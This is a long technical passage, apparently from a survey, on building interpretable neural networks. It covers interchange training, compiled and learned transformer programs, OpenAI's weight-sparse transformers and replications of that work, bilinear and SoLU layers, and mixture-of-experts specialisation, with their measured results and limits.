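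In a larger test, the network received four handwritten digits in a grid and had to name the top-right digit if the top-left one was 0 to 3, the bottom-left digit if it was 4 to 6, and the bottom-right digit if it was 7 to 9. The researchers assigned the identity of each digit to the matching quarter of an early layer. They kept certain digits out of certain positions during training and tested the network on the missing combinations. With standard training, the network got none of the test examples right. With interchange training, it got 94% right and matched the causal model on 95% of swaps, compared with 21% under standard training. But a network trained on images made by cutting up and recombining the training images got 91% right and matched on 92% of swaps, so this task alone is weak evidence that the swaps are needed.

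The two approaches differ more clearly on a language task, in which the researchers fine-tuned BERT to decide whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. When trained on recombined sentences, BERT answered perfectly but rarely matched the causal model after the researchers swapped its activations. With interchange training, it scored nearly 100% on both accuracy and agreement with the causal model.

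The method has limits even on tasks with a known solution. In a navigation task, the best network matched the causal model on only 12% of swaps when the test required a new direction of travel, and on 8% when it required longer routes than in training. Results also depend on which layers the variables are assigned to. In the digit task, assigning them to layers near the output didn't work, while in BERT the assignment worked best from the sixth layer onwards. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which applies the method to patients with type 1 diabetes, warns that different assignments can give different results.

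### Known circuits in more realistic networks

Interchange training swaps only the parts of a network that designers have assigned to a variable, so the rest of the network may also learn to contribute to the answer. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this bypass problem with a network that computes 3x + 2 using three nodes, only one of which has an assigned role. The network can give correct outputs, and the assigned node can pass every swap, while the other two nodes still affect the result.

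Their stricter version of the method also swaps activations in the unassigned parts and penalises the network if its output changes. They used it to train 86 small transformers with known circuits, 85 of them based on programs compiled with Tracr. The other uses a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had previously found in the language model GPT-2. That circuit works out which name should complete a sentence that mentions two people.

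For the 16 main models, the researchers continued training until the networks passed every swap in a validation set, including swaps of parts with no assigned role. Nodes outside the intended circuit often changed the output of networks trained with the original method, but had little effect under the strict method. When the researchers instead replaced a node's activity with its average, still only nodes in the circuit affected the output, but when they replaced it with zero, some other nodes did too. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may therefore not be entirely true, though many researchers consider ablation to zero unreliable. The penalty also applies only to inputs like those in training, so an unassigned part may become active on unusual ones.

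The strictly trained networks have much more realistic weights than Tracr's. For the program that computes the fraction of x's, a histogram of the weights in one MLP matrix nearly matches that of an ordinarily trained network, whereas Tracr's weights are almost all zero. This is a fairly weak test, because a histogram shows how large the weights are but not how they are arranged. The researchers therefore also ran ACDC, an automatic circuit finder, on all three kinds of network and ablated everything it rejected. On 11 randomly chosen tasks, the strictly trained networks' accuracy after ablation tracked that of ordinary networks more closely than the Tracr networks' accuracy did.

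Because each model's circuit is known, the collection can test the tools researchers use on other networks. ACDC found the true circuits significantly more often than a rival technique that had performed about equally well in earlier comparisons. But each model is very small and contains a single circuit, so a tool that succeeds on the collection could still fail on a large language model. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also uses Tracr and strict interchange training to produce test models with known mechanisms.

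### Letting training write the program

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, control less of what the network computes, because they specify only a language similar to RASP and let training choose a program in it. Each variable has its own part of the residual stream. Each attention head reads a fixed choice of variables and follows a rule that pairs each value of one variable with a value of another. Each MLP layer is a lookup table. Training starts with weighted mixtures of the possible choices and gradually sharpens them until only one choice remains in each mixture. A converter then turns the network into an equivalent Python program, which people can run in a standard debugger.

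On short inputs, the best programs exceeded 99% accuracy on five of seven tasks from the RASP paper. In a test of finding names in news articles, the best program scored 76.1 on a standard measure of accuracy, against 70.5 for an ordinary transformer. But ordinary transformers did better on most of the RASP tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues mostly attribute the gap to the training procedure, since they could often write a perfect program that training had not produced.

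The programs that training did find were often unlike anything a person would write. A human-written RASP program can sort with two layers and one attention head, but the best learned one used three layers with eight heads each. A smaller learned sorting program was about 300 lines of Python. One of its heads checks for a 1 when filling early positions and a 4 when filling later ones, and raises that digit's score if it is present.

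*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) repeated this work on nine tasks with five seeds for each configuration, 2,160 models in all. One program, trained to report how often each number appears in a list, scored 100% on a random sample of tests. But when given seven 4s, it counted them correctly and then answered six. Reading the code revealed that seven was not among the answers the program could give, because the training data contained no example with that answer. After the researchers added examples with larger counts and retrained with five seeds, all five models answered correctly on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven numbers.

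On other tasks, results depended heavily on the random seed, so a readable language didn't ensure that the same mechanism appeared each time. For a harder counting task, final accuracy on complete answers ranged from 32% to 100% across five seeds, even with improved training data. Only one of five sorting models passed an exhaustive check. Sharpening the choices could also destroy a good solution. At one stage of training, a network that added numbers got 90.5% of sums right, but the program extracted at that stage got only 14.2% right.

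Readable code can also be hard to understand. Two programs that ranked numbers by frequency were each more than 2,000 lines long. Lee and colleagues could trace why a program gave a particular wrong answer but could not work out the full algorithm. They could still check every line and run the program on every short input, which is far more than researchers can do with an ordinary network.

### Compiled circuits inside language models

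Since 2025, researchers have tried to put designed mechanisms into existing language models. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains a language model to reproduce, layer by layer, the internal representations of an algorithm compiled with Tracr. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026), a preprint by one independent researcher, uses no training. It adds dimensions to the residual stream of a finished model and writes arithmetic circuits into them.

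Tracr's constructions don't work unmodified in real language models, partly because these models rescale the residual stream before each layer. The scaling factor depends on the input and can vary more than 250-fold. Sah's circuits handle this by carrying a reference value r alongside each quantity x. Rescaling multiplies both by the same unknown factor λ, so the circuit can recover x/r by dividing λx by λr.

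With these circuits, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B reached 99.17% accuracy and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B reached 100% on addition, subtraction and multiplication of numbers with up to six digits. Multiplication was limited to cases with fairly short products. Fine-tuning the same models on 12,800 examples gave 42.2% and 61.7%. Granite's remaining errors disappeared when the circuit ran in 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic, so even a correctly designed mechanism can fail if the hardware rounds its numbers too coarsely. The circuits never switched on in 11,134 tests where they should have stayed off. Moving to another architecture, Google's Gemma 4 E4B, took more work, and Sah reports success there only for simple logic circuits in the early layers. Later layers failed.

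In *LM2*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) copied a small trained network into Qwen3.5-0.8B, a larger conversational model. The small network writes children's stories one character at a time. They trained it with neurons that are either on or off and sums that stay within a narrow range. These limits let the larger model's 16-bit arithmetic, which represents every whole number from −256 to 256 exactly, reproduce each calculation without rounding. In the runs they tested, the copy produced the same characters as the original. However, the limits made the small network worse at predicting text than a comparable small model without them.

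Exact copying would be very useful to the safety team from earlier. The team could study a small component once, put the same component into every successor, and expect its findings about the component's internal workings to remain true. Chawla and Dhiman even prevent one kind of bypass by having a signal in the network cancel the contributions of the host's own layers while the story writer is running. But whether the story writer runs depends on the host, because a routing program prompts the host to say whether a message requests a story and compares its scores for "yes" and "no". If a successor scored "no" higher for a story request, it would write the story itself, using whatever mechanism its training had produced.

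### Tasks with no written algorithm

All the methods that fix content completely start from an algorithm someone has already written. Weiss and colleagues don't expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP or any other programming language. Lindner and colleagues think nobody will ever compile a full language model with Tracr.

People can write an algorithm for language when they control the grammar. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) presents a hand-written RASP program for a set of artificial sentences. The program matches each sentence against patterns, such as a noun phrase, a verb and two more noun phrases, to work out who did what to whom. It handles added phrases such as "on the table", which can lead a parser to pick the wrong noun. Ordinary conversation has no comparable list of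 patterns, and a designer would also have to specify the facts, judgement and style that go into a reply.

Richer languages make algorithms easier to write down, but designers still have to come up with the algorithms. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) introduces one such language, PSL, for the type of transformer used in language models. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) instead tries to recover programs from trained networks, which might eventually give designers algorithms that nobody had written by hand.

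AI systems may also take over some of the work of writing weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), frontier language models received a game's description and source code and wrote the weights of a network to play it. They appear to have first devised a rule-based strategy, then built it from units that act as on/off switches. Their notes explain what each unit is for, although someone would still have to check the notes against the weights. The same models scored higher when they expressed their strategies as ordinary code.

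The most general mechanism compiled so far is probably a computer processor. Chawla and Dhiman describe Qwenputer, in which other developers built a 32-bit processor into extra layers of Qwen3.5-4B. An extended version, QwenPU, can run a language model with 260,000 weights as an ordinary C program, though it needs about 25,000 tokens of internal work to produce each character of a story. Its designers know how the processor carries out every instruction, but the weights of the language model it runs came from training, so the processor's design does not explain why that model picks one word over another.

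## Weight-sparse transformers

Even when nobody can write the algorithm for a task, developers can restrict the kind of algorithm a network learns, for instance by limiting how many connections the network may have. A neuron with only a few connections can take part in only a few computations, which makes it harder for the network to spread one task across many neurons. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published the main experiment on whether such a limit makes a language model's circuits readable.

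### Training with few connections

Most of their models are eight-layer transformers in the style of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. The training data was Python code generated by larger OpenAI models. It included 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple and repetitive code and 25 billion tokens closer to ordinary code.

After each training step, the procedure keeps only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if it keeps half of the weights in a matrix containing 0.9, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.7, they become 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, because the next step still updates it, and a large enough update puts it back among the largest. Training starts with every weight in use and lowers the share of weights kept to its final level over the first half of the run. A similar rule limits the activations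 inside each layer.

The models have one dense part, a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token based only on the current token. The table stores common pairs of tokens so that the sparse weights don't have to, and it is easy to interpret.

Because the limit applies to the number of nonzero weights, the researchers could widen a network without adding connections. Making a network sparser without changing its size gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening it while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gave smaller circuits and better predictions. Training on more text improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger. A company that trained a successor on more text could therefore lose some of the interpretability it had designed for, even at the same level of sparsity.

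### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. In one, the model has to choose whether to open a file for reading or writing, based on the file's name. In another, it has to choose between ".add" and "+=", based on whether a variable defined earlier holds a set or a string.

To find the circuit for a task, they attach an adjustable number to every node. If the number is positive, the node stays. Otherwise, the procedure ablates it to its average. An optimiser then changes these numbers, but not the model's weights, to minimise:

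task loss + k × (number of nodes kept)

The constant k determines how much each extra node counts. Keeping or removing a node is an all-or-nothing choice, which gives the optimiser no slope to follow, so it uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The same nodes must be used for every prompt and position. The researchers look for the smallest set of nodes with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct answer. Before the loss is measured, the procedure may also rescale and shift the pruned model's output scores, though the researchers are not sure this step is justified.

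On average, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuits were also necessary, since performance on a task collapsed when the researchers ablated its circuit.

Part of the 16-fold difference may come from measuring size by counting edges. If ten nodes feed into ten others, a dense network has 100 edges between them, while a sparse network might have a dozen. Sparse circuits therefore don't necessarily have 16 times fewer nodes.

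### Closing a string

A small circuit may still be hard to understand, so the researchers analyzed three by hand. In one, which closes strings, an attention head finds the opening quotation mark and copies its type.

An attention head sets how much attention each earlier position gets by comparing the key at that position with a query computed at the current position. The neuron that responds to any opening mark supplies the key, and the neuron that tells double marks from single ones supplies the value that the head copies. If the head gave 90% of its attention to the opening mark and the other tokens carried no signal, it would add +0.9 to the residual stream for a double mark and −0.9 for a single one. The sign then determines which closing mark the model predicts.

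The query seemed to have the same value whatever the text. To check, Gao and colleagues replaced it with a constant across all the training text, which raised the loss by 0.000026 per token. Removing the query raised the loss by 0.000147 per token, so the constant preserved about four fifths of the query's effect.

The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 could give the same neurons and channels additional roles on other text. One node in the circuit kept its meaning across the training data, with positive values inside double-quoted strings, negative values inside single-quoted ones and values close to zero elsewhere. But the researchers picked it as an especially clear case, and other nodes were less specific.

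### Counting brackets

A Python list can contain other lists, so "[[1, 2], [3, 4]]" ends with two brackets while "[1, 2]" ends with one. In the circuit for choosing between these endings, one attention head averages an open-bracket signal over all the tokens so far. A second head makes the model predict a double bracket if the average exceeds a threshold.

If the threshold were 0.15, for example, the circuit would classify both lists correctly after ten tokens, when a nested list with two open brackets scores 2/10 = 0.2 and a flat list with one scores 1/10 = 0.1. After 40 tokens, the nested list would score only 2/40 = 0.05, and the circuit would treat it as flat.

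Gao and colleagues found this failure in the full, unpruned model, which closed long nested lists with a single bracket. They also predicted that unmatched opening brackets earlier in a file would raise the average, and a code comment containing them did make the model close a flat list with two brackets instead of one.

Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This is the paper's best evidence that a finding from a sparse network can carry over to an ordinary one, because the researchers had worked out the weakness from the sparse circuit. However, the shared failure only shows that the models behave similarly. A dense model might count brackets by another method that also gets worse with length, and the researchers don't report a dense circuit that would settle the question.

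They also describe this circuit less completely than the string-closing circuit. They removed some redundant parts by hand, including a layer that appeared to amplify the bracket count, and rescaled other parts to compensate. The circuit's six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the description have another 1,217. The researchers think this circuit would be difficult to trace without knowing the task in advance.

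The third circuit tracks whether a variable named "current" holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigned its value. When "current" comes up again, a second head finds the copied name and retrieves the value stored there. Gao and colleagues consider this circuit only partly interpretable. They chose all three tasks because they seemed simple, so it's unclear how many of the other 17 a person could explain.

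### Bridges to dense models

Since nearly all language models in use are dense, Gao and colleagues also tried to explain a dense model with a sparse one. They trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense model, connecting the two with a bridge before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that converts them back.

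The sparse model still learns to predict code, but training adds three requirements. First, the conversions must be accurate in both directions. Second, when the dense model runs the early layers and the sparse model runs the rest, the result must match the dense model's own prediction. Third, the result must also match that prediction when the sparse model runs the early layers and the dense model runs the rest. A transformer with four attention layers and four MLP layers allows 2^8 = 256 mixtures of sparse and dense layers, but the researchers trained only on mixtures that switch between models once.

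They then ran two small tests on a four-layer dense model. In the first, they gave it a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They calculated how one node in the sparse model would have changed if the mark had been single, used the bridge to convert that change into one for the dense model, and added the result to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply as they increased the strength of the change.

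The second test used the fact that "while True" needs a colon after it and "return True" needs a new line. The researchers changed a node that appeared to record whether a line began with a word such as "while" or "if". The dense model became more likely to put a colon after "return True", though the effect was weaker than in the first test.

Each test changed a single node that the researchers had hand-picked. The results suggest that the sparse model had captured information the dense model uses, but they don't establish that both models process it in the same steps. Each bridge also connects only one pair of models, so a safety team would have to train another sparse model for each successor. Bridges would help the team redo an earlier analysis on the successor, but wouldn't give it any reason to assume that the earlier findings still held.

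### The cost of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, in large part because graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that do this perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for all the others. When a sparse model's zeros are scattered irregularly, the chip either wastes time moving blocks that are mostly zeros or has to use the slower units.

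Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap, but they argue that networks with scattered zeros can never match dense ones in efficiency, even on chips designed for sparse networks. A more regular pattern, with two zeros in every group of four weights, ran faster, though generally by less than the theoretical factor of two. The researchers also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than GPT-3's 175 billion weights.

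They therefore don't expect anyone to build frontier models this way. They hope to train a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3 and learn from them which circuits to look for in larger, dense models. For frontier models, they suggest training a bridged sparse model on only a narrow kind of data, such as text involving deception or refusal, which would take less compute.

The circuits that matter most for safety are probably much larger than the ones above. In a comment on the summary that Gao and colleagues posted on the AI Alignment Forum, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to such circuits. He pointed out that the circuitry for a model's high-level goals presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have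 no simple description.

Limiting how many neurons are active reduces a model's efficiency less than limiting its connections. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories, with only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer active at a time. They estimate that cutting the number of active neurons in such models from 64 to 8 requires layers only about 2.3 times as wide to keep predictions equally good. They extracted circuits for 15 individual predictions, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. However, a circuit that explains one prediction is a weaker result than one that works for every example of a task, and each neuron in this model can still have hundreds of connections.

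### Circuits that pruning can create

In 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the OpenAI experiment with models trained on short English stories. The three tasks were choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and choosing between a full stop and a question mark. On the first two, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The replication measured circuit size in nodes, so the advantage of sparse models is not just a result of counting edges.

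But the researcher also found that pruning could produce circuits that the full model does not use. In a nonsense version of the first task, the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had never learned this rule, yet pruning found about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task. Removing a node changes what reaches the nodes after it, so a search through thousands of nodes can find a combination of removals that happens to produce the desired answer.

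Some nodes also served different functions before and after pruning. One had positive activations on men's names in the full model but negative activations on women's names in the pruned model. In another circuit, an attention head that normally focuses on the name spread its attention evenly over the whole sentence.

The clearest problem appeared in the task with two names. The correct pronoun refers to the first person named, as in "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". The researcher pruned the model using only sentences in which one name was male and the other female. On those sentences, a circuit can get the right answer by detecting the gender of the second name and outputting the pronoun for the other gender. This shortcut fails when both people are the same gender.

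The researcher ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability of about zero when the two names had the same gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% in those cases, so the model can't have been relying on the shortcut. Someone who studied one of those circuits would have wrongly predicted that the model fails on sentences it usually gets right.

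The way transformers rescale the residual stream may be part of the explanation. Pruning removes most of what the layers add to the stream, and the final rescaling magnifies what is left. So a few nodes can appear sufficient for a task even though they supply only a small part of the full model's answer. When the researcher held the scaling at the full model's values, the circuits needed many more nodes. Holding it fixed also improved the circuits' performance on names of the same gender in a larger model, but worsened it in a smaller one.

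The researcher blames the pruning method and concludes that these results are only weak evidence about sparse training itself. The replication also set removed nodes to zero, because this gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. The researcher suspects that using averages would have produced more faithful circuits, but would have taken about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task.

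One commenter on the replication proposed removing random subsets of the unwanted nodes instead of all of them at once. A circuit that depends on one exact combination of removals would then fail. In a stricter version, an adversary chooses the subset that does the most damage, but it must use the same subset for a whole batch of examples so that it can't exploit random noise in each.

Gao and colleagues had already conceded that their circuits fall short of a demanding standard called causal scrubbing. Under this standard, researchers must be able to swap any two values of a node that supposedly mean the same thing without changing the result. They must also be able to replace an irrelevant node's activity with any value it takes in training, not only the average. The circuits met the first requirement on some tasks but not all, and in early tests the second was much harder to meet than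 when only the average was used.

These doubts apply less to the bracket circuit than to the 16-fold comparison. The circuit was used to predict a failure that then occurred in the unpruned model, so pruning could not have caused it. The comparison, however, depends on pruning throughout. It could partly reflect how easy it is to find a small group of nodes in a sparse network that gives the right answers, whether or not the network normally uses them. The replication's author recommends repeating the comparison with a more faithful method.

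### Several circuits in one network

A better pruning method would not remove every ambiguity, because a network may contain more than one circuit that is sufficient for a task. Suppose two neurons each output +1 for a double quotation mark and −1 for a single one, the two kinds are equally common, and the network uses the sign of the sum. Each neuron's average output is zero, so replacing either one with its average leaves the sign unchanged. Two researchers could report different one-neuron circuits, and both would pass the test of sufficiency. Both would fail the test of necessity because the other neuron still gives the right answer, which is a good reason to run both tests.

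Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied the problem that behaviour alone may not single out one circuit. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) builds on such work and examines how far conclusions about sparse models depend on researchers' choices. Sheng and Fu trained eight-layer transformers with about 416 million weights to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a computer language for mathematics. A simple example is proving "p and q", given a proof of each. The models ranged from dense to 90% sparse, and even the sparsest was far less sparse than OpenAI's.

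Sheng and Fu listed the ten most important attention heads in a dense model and in a 75% sparse one. They measured overlap by dividing the number of heads on both lists by the number on either, so two lists that share eight heads score 8/12 = 0.67. The dense and sparse models scored 0.67 on average, but this is not strong evidence of a shared circuit, because many heads tied for importance and the program broke ties by head number, in the same order for both models. With random choices among tied heads, the overlap fell to 0.03.

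They also compared groups of connections, classified by layer, the type of component at each end, and their role in simple and compound proofs. The overlap was 0.16, about the same as for groups drawn at random, taking their importance into account. At other levels of sparsity, the overlap was above the random average.

Two networks with low overlap could still use the same algorithm. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 3 in one network could do the same job as head 90 in another. In an example that Sheng and Fu traced through both models, the dense and sparse networks took the same broad steps using different components. This is consistent with the hope that sparse and dense networks share general patterns, but a monitor attached to a particular component in one would still not work in the other.

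The circuits Sheng and Fu extracted seem to matter, whether or not they are unique. For compound proofs, such as one of "(p and q) or r", Sheng and Fu identified nodes that did not appear in the circuits for the simple steps. Removing these nodes from the 75% sparse model cut its accuracy on the five kinds of compound proof from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the simple steps stayed above 99%. They ran this test on models from a single training seed.

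### What individual weights do

Studying one weight at a time avoids having to choose a circuit. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim set a single weight to zero, record where in a large body of text the model's predictions change most, and have a language model describe those places. Each description is a short Python function, such as one that is true when the current word is "import" or "from".

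They then test the description by removing the weight everywhere except where the description applies. Suppose removing the weight throughout the text raises the loss by 10 units. If restoring it only where the description applies leaves an increase of 1 unit, the description accounts for 90% of the effect. If restoring it only in the other places leaves an increase of 8 units, those places account for 20%. The score is the smaller of 90% and 100% − 20%, which is 80%. A weight passes if it scores at least 75% and its description applies to no more than half of the text.

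The tests covered a sparse Python model from OpenAI, a sparse and a dense story model from the replication, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text. The stricter test required descriptions to hold up across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Weights that passed on one new sample | Weights that passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
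| Dense, stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract of a conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the results of the easier test. The stricter test lowers all the percentages but widens the relative gap between the story models from about twofold to more than sixfold. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the percentages by up to 30 points but did not change how the four models ranked.

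These tests leave out weights that are exactly zero because they need no explanation. In the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable description. Some may have a clear role that a short function about nearby words can't express, such as one that depends on whether the text refers to a person. Weights with a larger effect on predictions were easier to describe, and in the sparse models about a quarter of these larger-effect weights passed the strict test.

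A successful description specifies when a weight matters but not what it contributes to the calculation. It may also fail on unfamiliar text, since each model's samples all came from the same kind of data. Such a failure would be a serious problem for a safety team, because a monitor is most useful in situations that training did not cover.

### Sparse parts of a finished model

Training a sparse model from the start takes so much compute that researchers have looked for ways to extract similar parts from an existing dense model. Pruning, or removing weights from a trained network, may not be enough. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a vision transformer made its weights, but not its computation, more modular.

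Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, instead replace each dense weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, W ≈ AB. This creates a set of intermediate units, each connected to a few inputs through A and a few outputs through B. A unit with five inputs and five outputs has 10 connections but affects 25 entries of W, so a modest number of simple units can approximate a matrix with few zeros. Researchers can keep or ablate each unit separately, just as they would a neuron.

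Yan and colleagues applied this to all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small. The converted model accumulated small errors from layer to layer and had a loss of 3.90. Further training of the nonzero values lowered the loss to 3.44. A model of the same size, trained to be sparse from the start, reached 3.45 with the same number of nonzero weights. The conversion used about 21 million tokens, less than 1% of the 2.9 billion that the other model needed.

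On two of four tasks, circuits in the two models were about equally small for a given performance. On the other two, ablating the circuits from the model trained to be sparse did almost no harm or even helped, so those circuits were not necessary for the task. This is only weak evidence against the OpenAI models, because the model trained to be sparse was about 68% sparse, compared with 99.9% for OpenAI's, and had no limit on its activations.

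The method also works on much larger models, though so far it has replaced less of each one. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion weights, Yan and colleagues replaced a single matrix and again found circuits with fewer connections than a rival technique did. Another version of the method needs no text, only the model's weights. Yan and colleagues suggest researchers could apply it repeatedly during training to watch circuits develop.

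Unlike sparse training, this approach gives designers no control over what a network learns, because it redescribes mechanisms the dense model has already formed. The resulting circuits belong to the converted model, so they are evidence about the original only to the extent that the two models behave alike.

### Sparse circuits and the random seed

It is unclear whether sparse training leads separate runs to the same circuit. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models do poorly on largely the same tokens, with about as much overlap as between two dense models trained with different seeds. But two models can do poorly on the same token for different reasons, so similar errors don't establish that the circuits are similar. Korznikov and colleagues used one seed for all 35 of their models. The 100 runs in the replication started pruning from different points but did not vary the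 model's training.

Sheng and Fu come closest to a direct test. They trained three seeds at each level of sparsity and compared the attention heads between them. But they broke ties by the heads' numbering, a rule that had earlier produced an overlap of 0.67 where random choices gave 0.03. A high overlap between seeds could therefore come from the numbering instead of a shared circuit. A more convincing test would match components by what they do, then check whether, for example, the bracket circuit appears and fails on long lists in every run.

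## Modules, experts and concept layers

Besides making weights sparse, designers can change the function each neuron applies, sort neurons into groups, or reserve some of the network's units for named concepts before training starts.

### Neurons that compete

In most transformers, an MLP neuron applies its non-linear function to its own weighted sum, whatever the other neurons in the layer are doing. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, made the neurons compete. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's sum by a share that depends on the whole layer:

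SoLU(x)_i = x_i · e^(x_i) / Σ_j e^(x_j)

Suppose a layer has four neurons. If one receives 4 and the others receive 0, the first outputs about 3.8. If each receives 1, the total input is the same, but each outputs only 0.25. Spreading a concept over many neurons weakens the signal, so training tends to favor dedicating a neuron to it.

In randomised, blinded experiments, a much larger share of the neurons in SoLU models seemed to match concepts that people could easily understand. Anthropic's *Softmax Linear Units* reports little or no loss in performance. A forum post, *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, notes that there appear to have been only three evaluators, and that SoLU hurt performance until the researchers added an extra normalisation step. This step rescales the layer's output and so can magnify a pattern of small values, which partly lets superposition back in.

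According to the abstract, SoLU may make some features easier to interpret by "hiding" others, which become even harder to interpret. Someone who looked only at the neurons could then mistakenly believe they understood the whole layer. Counting readable neurons is therefore a poor way to measure how much of a network people understand, and a monitor built on those neurons could miss features the network stores elsewhere.

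### Layers that algebra can take apart

Bilinear layers make the calculation itself easier to analyse. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) credits Lee Sharkey with suggesting, in 2023, that layers of this form would help interpretability:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

W and V are weight matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them, with no other non-linear function. Its output is therefore a sum of products of pairs of inputs, and the weights alone determine how much each pair counts.

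Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, used this property to decompose layers without running them on any data. For any output of interest, the coefficients of the pairs form a symmetric matrix. Eigendecomposition, a standard operation on such matrices, rewrites the output as a sum of squares:

output = Σ_m λ_m (v_m · x)²

Each v_m is a direction in the input, and λ_m gives the strength and sign of its effect. For example, a neuron that computes x₁x₂ can be rewritten as ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². Input along the direction (1, 1) raises the output, and input along (1, −1) lowers it. Pearce and colleagues found that a small number of directions had interpretable structure in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models. They describe the layers as competitive in performance and recommend them as a drop-in replacement for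 current activation functions.

Because the weights stay the same for every input, this analysis also covers untested inputs. Sparse autoencoders, the more common tool, learn a dictionary of features from recorded activations, and *Weight-based Decomposition* notes doubts about how those features behave on unfamiliar data. But the simple formula describes only one layer. Two stacked bilinear layers give products of four inputs, and ten give products of 1,024, before counting attention.

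*Weight-based Decomposition* also reports that the features looked more interpretable when training penalised large weights and added noise. A designer can therefore always decompose a bilinear layer, but how the model is trained affects whether people can understand the result. Choosing a bilinear layer also doesn't determine which directions the model will learn in a new training run.

### Groups of neurons without fixed roles

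A network is clusterable if its neurons fall into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) found that trained image classifiers were often more clusterable than networks with random weights, even though they had not been trained to be. The researchers then encouraged clustering by adding a term for it to the training objective and by starting from weights that already had clusters. In multilayer perceptrons, this produced more clusterable networks with little loss of accuracy.

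Clear boundaries between modules don't guarantee that each module has a function a person could name, and they don't determine which module performs which function. *Seeing is Believing* points out that swapping neurons within a layer, together with their connections, leaves the ordinary training objective and the most popular penalties unchanged. Its method breaks this symmetry by giving every neuron a position in space and penalizing longer connections more. This may help explain why its modules mostly kept their places when the starting weights changed slightly.

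The same symmetry applies to a mixture of experts. Swapping two experts, along with the parts of the router that select them, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. A layer with eight experts has 8! = 40,320 equivalent arrangements, so an expert's number has no consistent meaning across training runs unless something else in the training setup gives it one.

Experts can nevertheless become specialised. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) examined ordinary mixture-of-experts language models with probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a concept from the activity of k neurons. In dense models, probes limited to one neuron often did badly and improved as k grew, as one would expect if the network spread each concept over dozens of neurons. In the mixtures of experts, a probe on one neuron often came close to the best F1 score, which combines the share of real cases a probe catches with the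 share of its detections that are correct. Performance also varied less from concept to concept than in dense models.

This is evidence that sparse routing reduces superposition, but the concepts closely match neurons inside the experts, so a whole expert may still handle many concepts. As with BERT, a probe may also detect information that the model doesn't use.

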